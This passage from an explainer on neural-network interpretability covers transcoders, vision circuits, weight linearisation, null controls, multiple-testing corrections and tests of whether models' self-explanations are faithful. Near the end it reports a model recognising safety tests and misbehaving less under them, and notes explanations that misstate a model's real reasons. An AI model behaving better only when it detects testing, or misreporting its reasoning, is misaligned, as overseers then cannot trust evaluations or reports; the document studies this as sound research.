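A transcoder trained on random inputs found these units. Olah then made one input, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised this input and produced the whole answer at once. The network has no such unit, but the penalty on active features favoured the extra feature because it replaced three active features with one. In this preliminary experiment, also training the transcoder to match the layer's slopes largely removed the extra feature.

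Cross-layer transcoders can also turn a calculation with several steps into a sum of one-step calculations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logical network whose steps are known. Once an early feature is active, letting it contribute to later layers adds little to the usual penalty. The outputs are still correct, but the intermediate step disappears from the explanation. Someone who wanted to know whether a model reasons through a problem or has memorised the answer could therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

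It is also unclear whether transcoder features are better building blocks than the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues switched off all but the most active neurons and found that transcoder features worked better. Shabalin and Piotrowski (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, 2026) found the same on Gemma 3 4B, but then applied a single learned linear correction to the remaining neurons' output. With this correction, the model's predicted probabilities were closer to the original's than with transcoders, even though the neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour.

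Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features were close copies of single neurons. In the late layers of the models they studied, these copies often accounted for about half or more of all feature activations. When they trained two transcoders with a million features each from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features appeared in both. This is close to the layer's neuron count of 20,480, which counts positive and negative activations separately. But transcoders had an advantage for very specific concepts. For three quarters of the two-word phrases they tested, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself, which was almost never true of single neurons.

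### A replacement model for image classifiers

The attribution graph for an image divided into hundreds of patches would be too large to read. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) simplifies the graph by leaving out the attention and MLP components. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer, averages each feature over all patches, and uses gradients to estimate how features in one layer affect those in the next. It then works backwards from the features that matter most for the predicted class, keeping the k most important features in each layer to produce a circuit.

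To evaluate a circuit, the researchers replaced all other features with their typical values and measured how much of the class score survived:

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with nothing) / (score with everything − score with nothing)

Average faithfulness across circuits of different sizes and 1,500 images was 94% for a vision transformer trained on labelled images, 85% for DINOv2 and 82% for CLIP. Random circuits scored about 30%. In a second test, of the connections inside the circuit, removing the circuit's features from one layer reduced the activations of its later features by only about 54% on average. So a circuit can preserve most of the class score while accounting for much less of how its features arise.

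The circuits were small enough to interpret. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the early layers contained features for the colour green, the middle layers added round shapes and round fruit, and from layer 9 one feature responded only to Granny Smiths. For a freight car, the circuit included a feature for graffiti, because many freight cars in the training photographs had graffiti.

The researchers applied this finding to seven classes with similar misleading cues. For each class, they used one image to find the cue's feature and then switched that feature off. The model's score for telling real members of the class from images that showed only the cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while its overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than a readable diagram, because the circuit predicted how a change to the original model would affect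 its errors. The method still cannot explain what the attention and MLP components do, since it measures their effects only indirectly.

### Linearising in the weights

All the approximations so far simplify how the output depends on the input or on activations. A different approach is to ask how the output for a fixed input x depends on the weights. If θ₀ contains the current weights and θ contains slightly different ones, then

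f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where ∇f contains the slope of the output with respect to each weight. This model is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of x. The neural tangent kernel compares these slopes for two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly a small training step on an input x′ changes the network's output for an input x. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in 2018 and proved that, for a standard type of network, it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. Each weight then needs to move only a tiny distance, and the initial kernel determines the whole course of training.

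The approximation becomes inaccurate when the weights move far enough to change the slopes. In the example network at (1, 1), raising both h2's bias and its output weight by 0.1 changes the output by −0.09, close to the −0.1 that the linear formula predicts. Raising both by 1 leaves the output unchanged, but the formula predicts a change of −1. Units that switch on or off cause further errors. At (0, 0), h2 is inactive, so the formula predicts that raising its bias has no effect, but raising it by 1.5 switches h2 on and lowers the output from 0 to −1.

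Linearisation can therefore help predict the effect of light fine-tuning, but it poorly describes how networks of ordinary width learn new features. When a hidden unit that starts out random learns to detect edges, the slopes of the network's output with respect to its weights change, whereas the linear model assumes they stay fixed.

### Training a readable model instead

A developer could avoid misleading approximations by training a model that people can read directly. Cynthia Rudin recommended this in 2019 for high-stakes decisions such as medical treatment and bail. An explanation that matched the network on every input could replace it, but one that differs must be wrong for some inputs, and people may not know which.

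The stroke models support this argument. Liu and Yang measured accuracy with the C statistic, the probability that a patient who had the outcome received a higher predicted risk than one who did not. The C statistic was 0.794 for logistic regression and for the explainable boosting machine, and between 0.789 and 0.792 for the neural networks and boosted trees. On these data, a hospital would gain no accuracy by choosing a model that is harder to interpret.

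Using a readable model instead of a neural network works mainly for tables with a modest number of meaningful columns. For photographs and text, nobody has built a readable model that performs as well as a large neural network. Even for tables, people may miss the errors in a readable model. An explainable boosting machine can contain many small steps that nobody intended, and a coefficient in a logistic regression can be misleading if its variable is closely related to others. An outside auditor also has to examine the model a company uses, even if a simpler one would have been better.

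If a global surrogate predicts the true outcomes as well as the network does on new data, the developer can use the surrogate instead. If it does worse, the network may have learned something useful that the surrogate lacks, and the developer can look for it in the inputs where the two disagree.

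## Checking an interpretation before relying on it

Analyses of activations, weights and fitted approximations can all give convincing results even when there is nothing to find. Neuroscientists demonstrated this problem in their own field in 2009 by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the scans found regions of the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

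*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a version of the language model BERT that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The researchers ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged each sentence's token vectors in every layer and calculated the principal components of these averages. Some components correlated with whether the review was positive or negative (p < 0.05, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real relationship). A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of sentences it had not been fitted to.

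The paper separates four ways in which an interpretation can fail:

- **Estimation error:** the result comes from chance, and would change with other data or another random seed.
- **Poor fit:** even the best explanation of the chosen kind describes the network badly, as a linear model does for the example network over the unit square.
- **Several explanations fit equally well:** the evidence cannot decide between them.
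- **Measuring something other than what is claimed:** for example, a probe reads a property from a layer, and the researcher concludes that the network uses it.

The random BERT combines the first and last of these. No single check catches all four failures, so a careful researcher works through several steps:

1. State the question and what would count against the answer.
2. Run a null comparison.
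3. Correct for the number of things examined.
4. Test the result on new data and other datasets.
5. Use the explanation to predict the network's behaviour on unseen inputs.
6. Intervene on the network where possible.
7. Report the uncertainty and the limits of the claim.

### Deciding what would count against the answer

"Layer 8 represents sentiment" can mean that a probe can read sentiment from layer 8 or that the network uses sentiment information there. The first claim fails if the probe does no better on layer 8 than on the word vectors that enter the network. The second fails if deleting the probe's direction changes the outputs no more than deleting random directions does. Choosing which claim to make before seeing the results keeps a researcher from switching to whichever one the results support.

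The test must also be one that an empty explanation would fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example from physics. A common requirement is that a simplified description of a system predict its own future states. A description that replaces every state with zero does this perfectly, since zero is always followed by zero. It passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. On all 129, it failed a second test, which checked whether it preserved chosen measurements of the original system.

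### Comparing with a random network

To run a null comparison, the researcher repeats the whole analysis on B networks with random weights and counts how many score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so even a small comparison can reach the 5% level.

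*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to a normally trained BERT, using 1,000 review sentences and 100 random networks. Probes on every layer predicted sentiment far better than guessing. But no layer's score differed significantly from the random networks' scores, although the later layers came closer to significance.

Random networks score well here because they preserve much of their input. Even if "terrible" and "wonderful" have random vectors, each word has the same vector every time. The average vector of a sentence therefore still depends on which words it contains, and a probe can learn which vectors go with bad reviews. Its success doesn't show that training taught the network anything about sentiment.

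For the example network, we can use a null family of 64 networks, in which each of the four hidden weights is 1 or −1 and each of the two hidden biases is 0 or −1. A linear probe on the hidden layer recovers XOR perfectly in four of them. These are the example network and the network that computes the distance between its inputs, each counted twice because its hidden units can be in either order. A perfect probe score therefore has a p-value of 4/64, or about 0.06, slightly above the 5% level. It is weak evidence because the task has only four possible inputs.

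### Choosing a stricter null

A fully random network is a weak null because it differs from the trained one in nearly every respect. If an interpretation does better on the trained network than on the random one, training made some difference, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the network is responsible or whether the researcher's description is right. Stricter nulls keep more of the trained network unchanged.

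| Null | What it keeps | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | Could chance alone give this score? |
| All weights random | The architecture and the inputs | Did training make a difference? |
| Random weights after the word vectors | The trained word vectors | Do the later layers add anything? |
| One block reset to random weights | The rest of the network | Does the result depend on this block? |
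| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between vectors | Are the individual units special? |
| A network from early in training | The architecture and part of the training | When did the property appear? |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment in which the choice of baseline matters. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model, Pythia-160m. The trained word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. With random blocks after these vectors, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. Trained blocks kept it slightly higher, and the difference was statistically clear by the final layers. Compared with guessing, the whole 0.45 would have looked like a map that the model had built layer by layer. The comparison with random blocks shows that the layers contribute something, but most of what the probe reads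 was already in the word vectors.

A null can also be useless for a particular method. Rotating the activations doesn't change how well a linear probe can do, because the probe's weights can rotate with them. The same null is informative about single units because it replaces each unit with a random direction, and in the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues such directions compared well with BERT's units. Random rotation can also expose a poor measure. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* randomly rotated a claimed mapping between the activations of two networks. The mapping's R² fell to about −0.96, far worse than always predicting the average, but a popular measure of similarity between networks did not change.

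### Methods that gave similar results on random networks

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image networks and found that some saliency maps still looked plausible. A map that mainly traces the outlines of objects will look sensible whatever the network has learned. This check is now a standard request. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, calls for researchers to randomise either the weights or the training labels and publish the result.

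Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the same for sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights of similar magnitude. They scored a language model's labels for 100 features from each autoencoder in the usual way. For the largest model, labels from the trained and random versions scored about the same. For smaller models, the trained version had a larger advantage.

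The labels' scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. High scores therefore seem to depend more on each token having a consistent vector than on the network being trained. For example, a random network can produce a feature that is active only on the word "serendipitous", and such a feature is easy to label.

Trained networks did produce different features, but the labelling score missed the difference. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

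H = −Σ pₜ · log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation. A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features represent more abstract ideas. In the random models it stayed lower. High entropy alone is not a sign of meaning, however, because the control with inconsistent word vectors had high entropy throughout.

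Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a stricter null. They kept the trained language model but restricted the autoencoder, for instance by forcing its directions to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The restricted autoencoders did about as well as normal ones, as Shi and colleagues also report. They scored 0.87 against the normal autoencoders' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 when used as probes, and 0.73 against 0.72 when used to edit the model's behaviour. The directions were not fully random, because training could still choose up to 36% of each one's squared length, but the scores show that letting an autoencoder learn its directions freely barely improves its results on the usual tests.

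In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some of them much rarer than others. Three of four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%.

Abdelhalim and colleagues checked another popular method, which predicts properties of things, such as what category they belong to, from a language model's word vectors. On one list of 541 concepts, the predictions scored 0.25. Predicting the list from itself scored only 0.27, so the method could not have scored much higher. Replacing the correct categories with random ones lowered the score only to 0.23, which suggests that the score is a poor measure of whether the model represents a dog as an animal. But the other properties were unchanged, so the drop could not have been very large.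 Shuffling all the properties lowered the score to 0.10, well below the original, so the word vectors probably do contain some of this information, although Abdelhalim and colleagues describe the shuffled scores as nearly as high as the originals.

The earlier experiments with randomised layers showed the same weakness in alpha, since some untrained weight matrices had values in the healthy range.

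### Correcting for the number of tests

The dead salmon's brain activity came from testing many places in the scan without allowing for the number of tests. The same arithmetic applies to layers and units. Suppose a researcher tests 20 principal components in each of 12 layers, which makes 240 tests. If nothing is there to find, each test still has a 5% chance of giving a false finding, so the expected number is

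240 × 0.05 = 12

This holds even if the tests are related. Related tests tend to produce false findings together, so a cluster of "sentiment components" in neighbouring layers does not show that the components are real.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, here 240, which gives about 0.0002. The chance of any false finding is then at most 5%. With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 passes the uncorrected test, while the corrected test requires about 0.21. The researchers who used the random BERT deliberately left out the correction and did not expect the model's correlations to remain significant with it.

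Bonferroni can miss real but modest effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false findings among those the researcher accepts. With m tests and a tolerated share q, the researcher finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k·q/m, and accepts the findings with the k smallest p-values. With 240 tests and q = 10%, a researcher can accept 24 findings if the 24th smallest p-value is at most 0.01. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) notes that exploratory studies with many variables often use this procedure because it is less strict.

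Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a related method to look for features connected with sentiment in a small language model. The autoencoder had 32,768 features, and Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active. For each one, Enkhbayar created a "knockoff", an artificial copy designed to have the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own with sentiment. A classifier was then given both the features and their copies. If the classifier relies more on a copy than on the original, this must be due to chance, so the number of such cases indicates how many of the apparent findings are false.

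The method selected 129 features, with a target of at most 10% (about 13) being false findings. A real feature can go unselected because its effect is weak or because another feature carries the same information, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the remaining 75% were noise or false correlations doesn't follow. The 10% limit depends on treating the activations as normally distributed, which is a rough approximation for features that are often exactly zero.

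### Testing on new data

Measuring a finding on the same data used to select it exaggerates its strength. If all 240 correlations come from chance and the tests are independent, the strongest will typically be about 0.17. On 300 new sentences, the same component's correlation would average zero. The simplest protection is to divide the data before starting. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used 60% of its text to train sparse autoencoders, 20% to decide what each feature meant and the last 20% to test those meanings.

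Testing an interpretation on new data from the same source can't replace a null comparison. The probe on the random BERT passed its test on held-out sentences because the connection between words and sentiment also holds for new reviews. Testing this way also doesn't protect against patterns specific to one dataset, such as the BERT unit whose meaning changed from song lyrics to historical events when the dataset changed.

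The finding may also hold for only one network. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that most studies of a network's internal mechanisms examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. Researchers then don't know whether a mechanism found in GPT-2 Small also exists in a larger GPT-2 or in a copy trained from another random start. This matters a great deal to anyone making a claim about language models in general, though not to an auditor who cares about one particular model.

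### Predicting unseen inputs

Several explanations can fit the available data equally well but make different predictions about other data, which is called underspecification. Suppose a researcher has seen the example network's outputs only for inputs where x1 and x2 are equal and below ½. The formulas 2·x1, 2·x2 and x1 + x2 all fit these outputs perfectly, and testing more inputs with x1 = x2 would not distinguish them. One input for which their predictions differ is enough. For (0.4, 0), the formulas predict 0.8, 0 and 0.4 respectively, and the network outputs 0.4, so only x1 + x2 still fits.

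The researcher could also narrow the choice by preferring small coefficients. The sum of squared coefficients is 2 for x1 + x2 and 4 for the other two formulas, so the researcher would correctly choose x1 + x2 here. But this preference is an assumption rather than evidence about the network, and it would lead to the same choice even if the network computed 2·x1.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned prediction into a general test of whether an explanation is faithful. They applied it to the reasons that language models give for their own answers. In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, then has to guess the first model's answer for a similar patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ and A₁ are its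 accuracies without and with the explanation, the score is

gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6/20, or 30%, because the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A negative gain means that the explanations made the predictor less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues used 18 language models, five predictors and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. They took the similar cases from real records that differed from the original in at most two features, because small invented changes could produce impossible patients and larger differences would test the predictor's general knowledge.

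Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 37%. The average gain was 43% on a diabetes dataset but only 6% on moral dilemmas. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrongly. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it avoided intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

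Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, so as a control, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gains fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 34.2% to 31.2% for the Qwen 3 models. This drop suggests that models have some knowledge of their own behaviour that an outsider lacks. But roughly nine tenths of the gain remained, perhaps because models that reach the same answer often share their reasons. A gain of 30% on its own is therefore weak evidence that a model has reported its own reasoning.

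The test also measures only the average case and mostly covers yes-or-no questions about tables, where the models had no obvious incentive to mislead. Some prediction errors were unavoidable because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. For one model with a gain of 35%, a predictor that always predicted the model's most likely answer would have reached 91%.

The same procedure works for other kinds of explanation. For the example network at (0.6, 0.6), the slopes would help someone predict the effect of raising x1, but the Shapley values would mislead anyone who read them as slopes.

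### Intervening when causes are redundant

A claim about mechanism also needs an intervention, but a simple intervention can mislead if the network has redundant causes, each enough to produce the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input x is 0 or 1, two units a and b both copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one unit is 1.

Switching off either unit a or unit b alone leaves every output unchanged, but switching off both fixes the output at 0. A researcher who tests one unit at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters. A researcher who looks for the smallest set of units that preserves the behaviour would find two answers, a alone and b alone. Because the two units are interchangeable, neither answer is simpler than the other.

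The researcher can instead set a to 1 while x is 0, which makes the output 1. The explanation "only b matters" predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting b to 1 rules out "only a matters" in the same way, which leaves the explanation that includes both. We know where the two routes are in this example, but researchers usually don't in a large network, and they may have to report that several explanations remain possible. Jiang's repeated deletion of probe directions is one way to search for the extra routes.

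Interventions can also test interpretations that have passed a null comparison. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, researchers assigned a meaning to sparse autoencoder features that were active unusually often before a particular token. This rule rejected all 16 null features, such as random directions. The researchers then removed each accepted feature from the model's activations and checked whether this harmed predictions of its token more than other predictions. It did for 45% of 405 features, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The rule therefore finds something real, but the intervention supported fewer than half of the meanings it assigned. Some of the others may also be correct, because another feature could have compensated for the removed one.

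A check should also include a positive control, a case where the effect is known to exist. If the intervention fails to detect the effect there, a negative result elsewhere is weak evidence that the effect is absent. The flaws that Liu and Yang planted in their stroke models served this purpose.

### Whether usefulness is enough

Some researchers think an explanation only has to be useful. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it has given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and now measures progress on practical tasks. The team spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, but writes that it learned more from trying to use them. For example, it had predicted that probes built from a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this prediction turned out to be mostly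 false.

The team's main example of success is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in safety tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because it often recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They could therefore tell that the original result was misleading without a complete account of the model.

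Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, also want to judge interpretability by the decisions and repairs it makes possible, without accepting weaker evidence. They say a method should beat simple alternatives such as rewriting the prompt or further training, work in other settings, and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. They also argue that a successful application is evidence that a finding reflects the model rather than an artefact of the analysis.

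That argument is incomplete, because usefulness tests need null comparisons too. Korznikov and colleagues' restricted autoencoders edited a model's behaviour as well as normal ones did. Either kind will do for someone who only wants to edit the model, but successful edits don't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. Similarly, a researcher can attribute the change in Claude's behaviour to its recognition of tests only after checking that subtracting other vectors of the same length doesn't have the same effect.

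The evidence an interpretation needs depends on the decision it will support. A developer who repairs a fault can measure whether the repair works, but an auditor who wants to state that a model contains no dangerous mechanism has no such measurement. Orgad and colleagues regard this problem as largely unsolved. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats plausibility, usefulness and faithfulness as separate qualities that need separate tests, because an explanation can seem plausible to readers without being useful or faithful.

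### Reporting the uncertainty

Suppose a probe labels 85% of 300 test sentences correctly. The standard error is √(0.85 · 0.15/300), or about 2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 89%. This interval reflects only the variation due to the choice of test sentences. To include other sources of variation, the researcher has to repeat the analysis with different random seeds, training sentences and wordings. Noël found that wording alone can change a probe's result considerably. Most of these repetitions take little compute because they can reuse stored activations.

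A report of this probe should give the range of scores across repetitions, the scores of the random networks used for comparison, and the number of layers the researcher tried before choosing this one. If the random networks reach 80%, the main result is the five-point difference, which needs its own uncertainty interval. The report should also list any other explanations that fit the results equally well. If the researcher did not intervene on the network, they can conclude only that sentiment is readable from the layer, not that the network uses it.
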